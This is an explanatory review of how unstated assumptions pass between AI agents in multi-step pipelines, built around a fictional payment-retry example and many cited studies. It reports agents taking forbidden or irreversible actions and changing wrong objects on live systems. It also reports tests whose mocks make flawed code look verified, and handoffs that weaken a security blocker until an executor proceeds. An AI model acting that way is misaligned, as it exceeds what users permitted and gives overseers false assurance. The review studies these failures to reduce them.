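# Unstated Assumptions Passed Between AI Models in Multi-Step Pipelines

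## What is an unstated assumption, and how does one model inherit it from another?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To make one do a job instead of just answering a question, developers wrap it in a program that calls the model repeatedly, runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back in. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls this program the harness and defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses that feedback to adapt its next action. A coding agent, for instance, edits a file, runs the program, reads the error message and edits again.

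An agent works from the text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take in at one time. This includes its instructions, the files it has opened, and the results of earlier steps. The quality of the work can fall as the window fills, so developers often split long jobs among several agents. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes a multi-agent system as several running instances of a model, with separate contexts, coordinated by ordinary code. When work passes through the agents in sequence, the system is a pipeline. Each agent sees only its own context, even when all of them run on the same underlying model.

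A handoff occurs when one model's output becomes the working material of another model, or of a fresh session of the same model. A fresh session counts because it starts as blank as a different model would. In a March 2026 article on long-running coding jobs, an Anthropic engineer described clearing an agent's context completely and starting a new agent from a written account of the current state and the next steps. The new agent has only that account and the files. "Handoff" has a narrower product meaning in OpenAI's developer documentation page *Orchestration and handoffs*, where it means moving control of a conversation to a specialist agent, such as one that deals with refunds.

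In a handoff, one model passes another an artifact, such as a summary, a plan, a specification, code or a set of tests. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handoffs from ordinary communication by who is responsible afterwards. Communication shares information, while a handoff also makes the receiver responsible for executing, checking, revising or reasoning from the artifact.

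### Designer, implementer, tester, reviewer

The usual software pipeline has four stages. A designer reads the user's request and writes a plan or specification. An implementer turns that into code, a tester writes and runs tests, and a reviewer approves the result or sends it back. The names vary (planner, architect, generator, evaluator), and some systems merge stages or loop between them.

The arrangement copies the division of labour in a software company, and two early systems did so literally. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, set up five roles in sequence. A product manager wrote a requirements document, an architect turned it into file lists and interface definitions, a project manager assigned tasks, an engineer wrote the code and a quality engineer tested it. The agents exchanged documents instead of chatting, and Hong and colleagues wrote that these "contain all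 necessary information". That claim was optimistic, because a document can fill every heading of its template and still omit why the architect chose one design over another. Researchers still run the original code as a baseline, as in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026).

The other system, *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), divided the work into design, coding and testing. Within a phase, two agents talked until they agreed, and the one taking instructions could ask for more detail before it answered. ChatDev passed only the agreed solution to the next phase, partly because the models of the time could not hold the whole conversation, and partly because Qian and colleagues thought that too much history would distract the next pair. A programmer agent could therefore question its partner about the current subtask but had no record of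 the discussion that led to the design.

In newer systems the planner may decide a great deal. The Anthropic engineer's planner expanded prompts of one to four sentences into full product specifications. From a single sentence asking for a retro game maker, it planned 16 features over ten rounds of work, including sound effects, music and shareable links that the prompt hadn't requested. The engineer had told it to be ambitious about scope but to avoid detailed technical design, fearing that a wrong detail would carry through to everything built on it. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) took the opposite approach to detail. Its planner had to resolve every ambiguity and leave no blanks for the user to fill in, so that the agent carrying out the plan would need "ZERO judgment calls". The prompt also told the planner to produce only the plan, which leaves no obvious place to note which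 ambiguities it had resolved, or how.

### Four conditions

An unstated assumption is a choice that meets four conditions:

1. The user did not state it in the request.
2. The output behaves as if it held.
3. Another choice would also have satisfied the request, but would have behaved differently.
4. The model did not report it.

The first three follow the definition that *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives for generated code. There, "differently" means that at least one input the request allows would lead to a different observable result.

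The third condition decides most cases. Someone who asks for a list of customers in alphabetical order hasn't said whether "de Vries" belongs under D or V. Either choice satisfies the request, but the resulting lists differ, so the choice meets the condition. The name of the variable that holds the list fails it, because the name doesn't affect the output for any input. Under the fourth condition, the choice must also be undisclosed. A model that writes "I filed these under V" has still made an assumption, but has stated it, so the next model or the user can object.

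A model can make an unstated assumption without being uncertain. Shi and colleagues focus on decisions that a model made while uncertain and then passed on as though they were settled. An unstated assumption can begin that way, but it can also begin when a model fills a gap with the usual answer and never considers another. Such assumptions are common because almost any piece of work settles questions that the request left open. "Actions carry implicit decisions", as the software company Cognition put it in a line quoted by LangChain.

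Silent inheritance happens when a later model relies on an earlier model's unstated assumption without questioning or mentioning it.

### An invented example: the retried payment

The shop, the pipeline and the customer in this example are fictional. The behaviour of the payment provider is not.

To charge a card, a shop's server sends a request to a payment provider and waits for a reply. If none comes within, say, ten seconds, the server gives up and the request times out. The shop then can't tell whether the request never arrived or whether the provider took the money and replied too late. A draft standard from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, says that a client in this position doesn't know whether its request took effect or whether it can safely send it again.

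Providers handle this with an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to a charge. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the first result and does not charge again. The protection works only if the shop sends the key. *API idempotency*, from the large provider Adyen, says that leaving out the key turns the protection off. *Advanced error handling*, from the provider Stripe, warns that a new key can start a second operation.

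Now the example. The owner of an online shop asks a coding pipeline to add automatic retries for failed payments.

The designer writes a specification that includes the line "On timeout, resend the charge up to three times." This instruction relies on two unstated assumptions. The owner asked about failed payments, and the designer has counted a timeout as a failure even though its outcome is unknown. The designer has also assumed that the provider treats repeated requests as one, so resending can do no harm.

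The implementer follows the line exactly, writing code that sends the charge, waits ten seconds, sends it again on a timeout, and stops after the third resend. It attaches no idempotency key because the specification does not require one.

The tester cannot move real money, so it writes a simulated provider that times out twice, then replies, and records one charge per order no matter how many requests arrive. The tests all pass, confirming that the code resends no more than three times, that it stops once it gets a reply, and that the customer pays once. The tester built the designer's assumption into the simulated provider, so the last result is worthless, but to anyone reading the test report it looks like evidence that resending is safe.

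The reviewer compares the code with the specification, finds that they match, sees the passing tests and approves.

Some weeks later, the provider is slow one afternoon and takes fifteen seconds to reply. A customer buys a pair of shoes for €50. The first charge goes through, but the shop stops waiting before the reply arrives. It resends the charge three times, and each time the charge goes through but the reply comes too late. The customer has paid €200, and the shop's records show a failed payment. If the first resend had received a prompt reply, the customer would have paid only twice.

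| Stage | What it had to go on | What it took for granted | What would have exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A wish to recover failed payments | That nobody needs telling not to charge twice | A question about what should happen when the outcome is unknown |
| Designer | The request and general knowledge of payment systems | That a timeout is a failure, and that the provider merges repeats | The provider's rules on retries, or a note beside the line |
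| Implementer | The specification, the shop's code, the provider's software library | That the designer had checked that resending was safe | The library's documentation, which describes the key |
| Tester | The specification and the finished code | That the real provider merges repeats | A stand-in that charges for every request without a key |
| Reviewer | The specification, the code and the passing tests | That code which matches the design is right | Asking what happens if the first charge succeeded |

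The designer could have reported the assumption with the least effort, in one sentence. The implementer had the best chance of discovering it, because it was working with the provider's library. Every stage after the first did its job as the pipeline defined it by checking its work against the artifact it had received, but none checked that artifact against the provider's actual behaviour.

Stand-ins like the tester's are common, and models often get them wrong. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined more than 1.2 million code changes from 2025, across 2,168 repositories, and found that coding agents were more likely than other authors to add simulated components to tests. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examined 660 generated test suites that ran without crashing, some from the model DeepSeek on its own and some from three coding agents built on it. When DeepSeek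 worked alone, the main fault was a stand-in that behaved wrongly or returned the wrong values (71.43% in Java, 68.75% in Python). The agents more often failed to check properly how the code had used the stand-in, and missing checks alone made up over 44% of their faults. In the shop's case, the missing check would be whether every resend carries the same key. Neither study traced such faults to a designer's assumption, so they make the tester's step plausible but do not show how often it happens this way. One reason to expect it is that, in Anthropic's experience with agents that divide work by role, the agent that writes the tests does not know why the implementer made its choices.

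### Errors, lost requirements and deception

Small changes to the example separate an unstated assumption from three neighbours that can do the customer the same harm.

If the designer had written that the provider ignores duplicate charges even without a key, that would have been a factual error, which is an easier problem because anyone can check the written claim against the documentation. Unlike a factual error, an unstated assumption may be correct. Stripe's own libraries can generate a key and reuse it when they retry a request automatically, so the designer's line would have done no harm if the implementer had switched on that feature instead of writing its own loop. But an application that retries across separate calls to the library, as the shop's loop does, has to create and store the key itself. The designer therefore made an assumption whose truth depended on code that had not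 yet been written. The two categories overlap, since an assumption about the world can turn out to be false, as this one did. It is still called an assumption because the question was open and nobody reported how the designer had settled it.

If the owner had written "never charge anyone twice" and the designer had left that sentence out of the specification, a requirement would have been lost in transit. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives a case of this kind, in which a reviewing agent flags a missing approval, the handoff note describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent asks to send the message it was forbidden to send. Anyone who compares the reviewer's finding with the note can see what was lost. But the owner's original request contained nothing about double charges, so comparing it with the specification reveals much less, and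 a reader has to think to ask about double charges before they can find the gap.

Deception would require the designer to represent the risk of double charges and omit it on purpose, for instance to get the design approved. An unstated assumption requires only that the designer make a choice and not report it. The line in the specification would read the same in both cases, so the implementer could not tell from it whether the omission was deceptive.

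## Why do models fill gaps in a request without saying so, and how often?

No request describes everything about the finished work, because listing every detail would take about as long as doing the job, and many details haven't occurred to the person asking yet. Writing even a program of about ten lines means settling 3.8 open questions on average, by Wu's count. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who builds a travel assistant and tells it to be friendly and to avoid handling bookings, but never says whether it should mention visas. Requirements like this are easy to miss because they matter only on some trips, so developers tend to add them after something has gone wrong.

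*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork. Each job had paid at least $4,000, yet the clients' opening requests left out requirements that were critical to delivery, and many of these came out only in conversation with the freelancer.

When a request has a gap, a model can ask about it, fill it and say so, or fill it without saying so. Only the last produces an unstated assumption, and it is the most common outcome in most published tests.

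### How often models ask

In an early study, *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) gave models programming problems with missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements and let them ask questions. More than 60% of the responses were code rather than questions.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, separated the three outcomes for deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. To find out what people leave out, they collected two weeks of questions from three junior researchers, who reworded each question until the answer satisfied them. The first versions most often lacked scope (such as a period or a population), precise terminology, or preferences about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from 886 benchmark questions and graded the answers against the original, complete questions.

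The table gives the results for the vaguest versions. "Unaware" means that the agent showed no sign of having recognised that anything was missing.

| Question set | Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | −62.8% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | −64.8% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | −60.2% |
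| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% | −35.5% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% | −25.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi-DR | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% | −52.8% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% | −43.6% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% | −45.4% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi-DR | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% | −40.0% |

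Some loss of quality was inevitable, since the agents had no access to the details the researchers had deleted. It is more worrying that the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, because a reader who checked them would have found little wrong. One question concerned a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

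In three of the four kinds of vague question, the runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than the unaware runs. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents recognise mainly the worst gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that disclosure does harm. It also doesn't measure the main benefit of disclosure, which is that the reader can object to the assumption. The true disclosure rates may be lower than those in the table, because the classifier read the agents' reasoning as well as their reports and could count an assumption as stated even if it appeared only in the reasoning.

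### Recognising a gap and acting anyway

Models seem to fill some gaps without saying so even when they can recognise them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models that are now old (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5) on 1,000 trivia-style questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models almost always answered it, and even the one that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

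Part of that gap may reflect the models' tendency to agree when someone suggests that a question is unclear, since they also called many clear questions ambiguous.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, ran a cleaner test. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations carry that name. The search tool either listed both, or showed one and reported a total of two. Across 36 earlier agents, the agents went ahead with a cancellation in 20% of runs when they saw both reservations and 54% when they saw one and the count. Most of these agents could report the count correctly when asked separately, but most of those still went ahead in at least a quarter of runs.

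The newest models in the study (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) did much better. Whenever the count revealed a second reservation, they opened it and then never cancelled either one without asking. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they acted without asking in 93–100% of runs. They couldn't have distinguished this case from one with a single reservation, because the results looked the same, so they would have had to ask every time. Older results therefore overstate how often current models ignore a visible warning, but we can learn little from them about gaps that nothing in the agent's context reveals. The shop owner's request for payment retries had a gap of this kind, since it didn't mention double charges.

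### Rewards for finished work

The usual explanation for silent gap-filling is training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further by rewarding responses that human raters prefer or that pass automatic tests. A complete answer can earn that reward, but a clarifying question usually leaves the task undone. Su and Cardie argue that models therefore learn to hide their doubts, but they did not test this by varying the reward.

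Comparisons between models in the same harness give some indirect support. In Wen and colleagues' tests, DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 used the same agent framework and search tools, but on the vaguest questions DR Tulu asked for clarification in at most 1% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6–18.1%. The difference must come from the models themselves. The training reward could explain it, since DR Tulu's developers trained it specifically to produce research reports, but DR Tulu is also a small model, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

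Rewards can teach a model to ask questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model with rewards for useful questions. By asking about three questions per task, the model recovered 88% of the success rate achieved with full instructions. This makes it more plausible that ordinary training rewards suppress questions, but doesn't prove it.

Training also can't fully explain this behavior, because the same trained model can behave very differently in different settings. Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120b from low to high, which lets it work through a problem for longer before acting. At high effort, it opened the second record in over 90% of runs, up from under 10% at low effort, and acted wrongly in under 5%. This means that at low effort the model was skipping a check it could make.

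### Output with no room for a remark

An agent usually acts through a tool call, a structured command such as "deploy" with a server address filled in. The command has a field for the address but no field where the agent can note that it was unsure which server was meant.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) measured how often agents say anything alongside such a command. Each of the 52 scenarios gave the agent a stored memory about the user that contradicted a written procedure from the developer. In one, the memory was that all the user's recent deployments had gone to an old server, while the procedure required a new server. The user then said only "Initiate the deployment process." Pandey ran three open-weight models (two from the Llama family and GPT-OSS-20B) with the memory and procedure in different orders, and also with an added rule that the procedure takes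 precedence, for a total of 1,383 completed runs.

In 887 of the runs, the model settled the contradiction by calling a tool, and in 876 of those (98.8%) it wrote no accompanying text. Across all runs, the model disclosed nothing about the contradiction in 89.0%, stopped to ask in 5.9%, and went ahead but mentioned it in 5.1%. A simple word-matching rule sorted the responses, so some unusually worded disclosures may have been counted as silent.

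Eleven tool calls came with text, so the format allowed disclosure, and Pandey's conclusion that it was "structurally unavailable" in the tool-call runs seems too strong. The format does steer models towards a bare command, which explains much of the silence. But models also failed to mention the conflict in 354 (70%) of the 506 runs in which they wrote any text. GPT-OSS was the exception, accounting for 79 of the 82 runs in which a model stopped to ask.

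After the rule was added, GPT-OSS stopped to ask 11 times instead of 31, which is reasonable where the rule settled the matter. But in conflicts over permission, where the user's memory forbade an irreversible action that the procedure required, the share of runs in which GPT-OSS took the forbidden action rose from 28% to 90%. A general rule meant to keep an agent from stopping unnecessarily over details such as server addresses may also keep it from raising a serious objection.

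Zhao and colleagues also found that agents often did not mention a second record after acting. They gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool for undoing the action, so that an agent could act first and mention the second record afterwards. Being able to undo the action made the cautious agents more willing to act. Twelve of the 13 acted in at least some runs when the search reported a second record, but 11 of those told the user about it in no more than half of the runs in which they acted.

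### Tools that offer no way to ask

An agent can ask the user a question only if its harness provides a way. Some harnesses include an "ask the user" tool. In others, the agent has to stop work and write the question as its final message, which looks much like giving up.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, compared harnesses on DevOps work, which means updating and operating live software systems. They wrote 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release, and based each on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. For every task they kept the system and the correct action fixed and varied the instruction in three ways:

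- **Intent:** how clearly the user said what to do (four levels).
- **Target:** how precisely the user identified the object, from its full name down to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates (four levels).
- **Reach:** whether the action would affect a contained area or a shared, live system (two levels).

Each task had 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 prompts. Five combinations of model and harness ran all of them with confirmation prompts switched off. A program compared the system before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the right thing and nothing else.

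As the target became vaguer, the share of runs in which agents acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%, but the share of those actions that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 67.9% with a fully named target to 8.6% with the vaguest. Agents acted almost as often on shared systems (64.0% of runs), where actions were more dangerous, as in contained areas (65.5%). Depending on the combination, 27.0–46.3% of all runs changed the wrong object or went further than the task required. Among runs in which the agent acted, the range was 55.8–67.8%.

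The harness made a large difference for one model, Codex-5.1-mini, which asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% under OpenCode, an open-source one. Under OpenCode it acted more often (57.5% of runs, against about 48%) and more often stopped after only describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model determines how inclined an agent is to check with the user, while the harness affects whether it actually asks. They conjecture that the rate is higher under Codex because that harness has an explicit tool for asking questions.

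Their experiment can't confirm this, because they compared whole harnesses and did not switch the tool on and off within one. Harnesses also differ in their built-in instructions, which could have the same effect. The other model they tried in two harnesses, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed much less. It asked in 44.5% of runs under Anthropic's Claude Code and 38.3% under OpenCode. Within OpenCode, the rates ranged from 38.3% for Haiku to 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4, a wider spread than changing the harness produced for either model.

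The agents asked questions more often as the target of a request became vaguer, but the rate did not rise steadily as the intent became vaguer. Ji and colleagues argue that an agent that finds three old branches can ask which one the user means, whereas a vague purpose doesn't suggest a particular question.

### Asking without knowing what to ask

In SWE-Clar, each agent could question a simulated client before writing any code. The client was played by another model that knew the full requirements. The agent was instructed to clarify critical details and could ask as many questions as it liked. If agents leave gaps unresolved mainly because they have no way to ask, they should uncover nearly all the missing details in this setup.

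Asking questions greatly improved the results. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking questions and 49% with them, and GLM-5.3 Flash went from 5% to 39%. A task counted as passed only if the finished software satisfied every test. When the same models had the complete requirements from the start, they passed 75% and 71%. The nine models in the study stopped asking questions when the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They had learned parts of others and could infer some from the project files, but they still began building with many details unsettled, even though asking another question carried no penalty.

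Li and colleagues also let the two models keep asking questions while they wrote the code. Pass rates fell to 26% and 13%, possibly because the models lost track of which earlier assumptions the new answers had replaced. A way to ask questions is worth having, but an agent can only ask about gaps it has noticed.

### How vagueness changes the failures

A vague request affects the kinds of errors a model makes as well as their number. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Onagh and Nayebi had 72 people with some training in requirements each write one of two Python programs with ChatGPT-4o. One group started from a short task description. Another first filled in a basic template covering goals, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions. The third completed a longer template, which also asked what must always hold, what must never happen, and how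 to treat edge cases and ties. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests, sorted by type of failure, on each program.

| Share of hidden tests failed, by type | No specification | Basic template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule that must always hold | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Left out a constraint | 76.5% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Relied on an unsupported assumption | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
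| Mishandled an edge case | 48.1% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
| Broke ties wrongly | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

The full template cut the average number of failures from 21.5 to 11.4, with the biggest drops in broken rules and unsupported assumptions. The basic template cut failures by only 8.7%. It had a heading for assumptions, but a heading doesn't help much if the person filling it in can't think what to put there.

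The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the adjusted analysis, the full template's advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Filling in the template also made people think harder about the task, so the added text may not account for all of the benefit. The hidden tests included "plausible domain rules" that the description never stated, so some failures were reasonable choices that differed from the researchers'.

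People without a specification also overestimated how many tests their programs would pass by about 23 percentage points, while those with the full template underestimated by about 22. When a model fills a gap without saying so, the code tends to look finished, and people who haven't written down what the program must do have little to check it against.

### When the default is right

Many of the choices models make silently are good ones. Yang and colleagues left 60 plausible requirements for three everyday tasks out of the prompts and checked whether three models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for those that applied in particular circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. SWE-Clar reports a similar pattern for software.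 GPT-5.6 Luna satisfied 37.5% of the individual requirements without asking anything, but it passed only 6% of the tasks because one wrong guess is enough to fail a task.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that speakers in the human conversations it examined also seldom asked about ambiguous wording and preferred to act on a presumption. An assistant that asked about all 3.8 open choices in a ten-line program would annoy its users, who would soon stop reading the questions. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission prompts they see. Users can't avoid the problem by spelling everything out either, since Yang and colleagues found that models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%.

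Defaults are unreliable because they can change between versions. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left out as for those it stated. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Some developers may have relied on that quality without asking for it. If a pipeline uses different models for design and implementation, they may fill the same gap differently, though each choice would have been sensible on its own.

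## What does a handoff do to an assumption, and why does the next model accept it?

The designer in the shop example wrote "On timeout, resend the charge up to three times." The number three might have come from the owner, the provider's documentation, or the designer's sense of what such code usually does. The implementer should keep the number if it came from the owner, could look it up if it came from the documentation, and can question it if the designer guessed, but it can't tell from the specification where the number came from.

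Handoffs make the difference harder to see because an artifact is usually much shorter than the work that produced it. The next agent can start without knowing why the designer chose three, or how sure it was, so reasons and hedges are easy to leave out. Shi and colleagues built the LaunderBench benchmark around guesses that come to be treated as settled facts in this way.

### What a summary leaves out

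Much the same happens within a single long session. When the context window fills up, many harnesses replace the older material with a shorter account, which developers call compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) is a case study of a coding agent whose context was compacted. The agent had reasoned that an extension might be able to intercept a program's copy-to-clipboard function, and it went on investigating as if an extension could.

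The researchers compared several ways of compacting the session. When the shortened record kept the agent's own prose word for word, the agent still had the plan in 48–70% of runs when it reached the relevant code, compared with 33% for a digest and 23% for the harness's default summary. One of the shortened records showed the agent that it had read a certain file but not what it had concluded from it. These figures concern a single decision, so the results could be quite different in other sessions.

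### How a requirement turns into a caveat

A summary can also keep a point but change how strongly it is stated. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues followed requirements from the agent that found them to the agent that had to obey them, and the missing approval became "a formality" in a summary.

Each task was an invented office request with one unresolved condition that ruled out the obvious next step. In the approval case, the message was a summary for a vendor that still needed a security review. Other tasks involved exporting customer data or changing audit logs. Three separate model calls handled each task:

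1. A reviewer, which saw the full policy record, identified the blocking condition.
2. A second call wrote the handoff, including a recommended action.
3. An executor, which saw the handoff but not the policy record, chose an action from a fixed list.

In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, the reviewer identified the condition correctly, and the permissions stayed the same throughout. A misunderstanding by the reviewer therefore can't explain any forbidden action the executor then took.

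Sun and colleagues described each blocking condition, or blocker, with four fields:

- **Stop status:** the action is forbidden for now.
- **Prerequisite:** what has to happen first, here the security approval.
- **Authority:** who can settle the matter.
- **Fallback:** what the agent may do meanwhile, such as request the approval.

They counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff omitted it, left out the parts needed to act on it, or reduced it to a caveat or something to look into later. The table compares handoffs that passed the blocker on directly with five kinds that reworked it.

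| Kind of handoff | What the writer did | Blocker deactivated | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Copied the blocker across | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-hop compression | Shortened the account over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral | Left the missing approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence | Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
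| Plan assimilation | Put an existing plan first, so that the blocker looked like an adjustment to it | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | Brought in a similar earlier case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Compression deactivated the most blockers, but ownership deferral led to about twice as many forbidden actions, possibly because compression mostly leaves things out, while a deferring handoff can give the executor a reason to go ahead. In one case, an old memory note served as the authorisation that nobody had given. When the compressed version kept the record's structure, compression deactivated only 27.8% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions.

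The rates do not measure how often ordinary agents write handoffs like these, because the researchers set up each condition to produce a particular kind of weakening. In the multi-step versions, one model also wrote the whole sequence of stages in a single response. Results varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro took one in 58.3% of runs with extended reasoning and 43.1% without it.

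### A safe action can follow a damaged handoff

Sun and colleagues tested repairs on 64 of the weakened handoffs, running each through two executor setups. Without repair, the executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. Restoring all four fields raised recognition to 99.2% and reduced forbidden actions to zero. The full repair also replaced the recommended action, so the executors received more than a better description of the problem.

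The stop status mattered most. With every other field restored, recognition reached only 40.6%, and 7.0% of runs still ended in a forbidden action. Omitting any one of the other fields left recognition above 90%, with no forbidden actions. In a related test with newly written handoffs, restoring the stop status alone cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Restoring the prerequisite alone, which showed that approval was missing but did not tell the executor to stop, cut the rate only to 73.4%.

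The researchers also left the damaged handoffs unchanged but told the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting. The rate of forbidden actions dropped from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though the blocker was still deactivated in 95.3% of the handoffs.

Anyone who looked only at the final action would conclude that the pipeline had handled the condition. But a later agent may work from the same handoff without the extra instruction, which would put it in the same position as the executors that mostly went ahead. The shop could have the same problem. If its implementer switched on the library's automatic idempotency keys, customers would pay once and every test would pass, but the specification would still not mention keys. A developer who later rewrote the payment code from that specification could remove the protection without knowing it had been there.

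### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Every run of *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* involved a known condition. An agent had found the blocker, and a correct record of it existed. An unstated assumption has no such record. A faithful handoff would have passed on the shop's specification with the gap still in it, and a repair that restores the original wording would not have filled that gap. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often unstated assumptions do harm.

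The results suggest that stating an assumption once may not be enough. If a handoff can reduce a formal security requirement to a caveat, it can easily drop "assuming the provider ignores duplicates" from the end of a sentence, leaving the assumption unstated at the next handoff. The results for single fields also suggest that a note should include what the next agent must not do until someone has checked, since naming the missing prerequisite changed little.

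The authorisation check suggests that similar checks might catch gaps nobody recorded, if someone has anticipated the general kind of gap. A standing instruction to ask, before any step that moves money, what happens if the step runs twice could have caught the shop's problem, whatever the designer had left out. Sun and colleagues did not test such checks.

### Guesses that change along the way

A guess may also pick up new content as agents restate it. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took statements from a fact-checking dataset for which there was too little evidence to support or refute them. They passed each statement through five agents in a row and asked every agent to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, but gave the agents no evidence they could use to verify it.

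When the same model filled all five positions in a chain, 74.7% of outputs still meant the same as the original claim after the first agent and 62.7% after the fifth. In a chain of five different models, the figure fell from 93.5% to 31.3%. By the end of the mixed chain, a fifth of the outputs contradicted the original claim, and on average 59% of the pieces of information in an output had no support in the original claim.

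The agents always ran in the same order, and equivalence fell from 79.3% to 41.6% at the fourth agent alone, Mistral 7B. That drop could be due to the model itself, its position, or what the first three agents had done to the text, so mixing models was not necessarily the cause.

Cao and Dou then attached a record to each claim giving its support status, source, evidence and history. After five agents, 97.0% of claims in the same-model chains and 95.7% in the mixed chain kept their meaning. That is a large improvement, but the new format also gave each claim its own field, which may have encouraged agents to copy the claim instead of rewriting it. Cao and Dou did not separate this effect from that of the record's contents, and they used small models (4 to 8 billion parameters). They also did not test whether agents would act more cautiously on claims marked as unsupported.

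### How far a planted falsehood spreads

A damaged message would matter less if the next agent questioned it. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta et al., 2026) measured how often agents build on a false premise given to one member of their team. The benchmark has 900 tasks in software engineering, DevOps and data engineering, for teams of two to six agents. In 226 of them, the researchers planted a false statement in one agent's context, for example about which port two services use to communicate. Another model then judged whether each later response treated the statement as true, by repeating it or relying on it.

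The share that did so was 17.7% for GPT-4.1 mini, 20.7% for Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 40.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These are all small models, and today's strongest may do better. In a separate test with the Llama model, the share rose with plausibility, from 40.1% for the least plausible falsehoods to 81.1% for the most plausible. When a model fills a gap with the usual answer, the result will nearly always look plausible, so the higher figure may be the better guide to how the Llama model treats unstated assumptions. However, the planted statements were explicit, which gave the other agents something to dispute.

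Mazumder and colleagues used another 232 tasks to test whether important information survives. They attached a unique label to a constraint, such as a rule about where software components may come from, and searched for the label in later outputs. Teams that merged several branches of work lost the label more often than teams working in a simple chain, but they also spread planted falsehoods less.

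| Model | Label lost per step, chain | Label lost per step, merging | Relied on falsehood, chain | Relied on falsehood, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16% | 33% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 27% | 24.1% | 15.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 3% | 16% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 40% | 65% | 55.9% | 25.6% |

An agent that combines several inputs may tend to discard anything that appears in only one of them, whether it is a vital constraint or a mistake. In one task, an agent had labelled a rule about approved software sources a "Critical Security Constraint", but the agent that merged this work with another agent's produced a complete deployment file without the rule. If that is typical, a note about an assumption is especially likely to be lost where a pipeline's branches merge.

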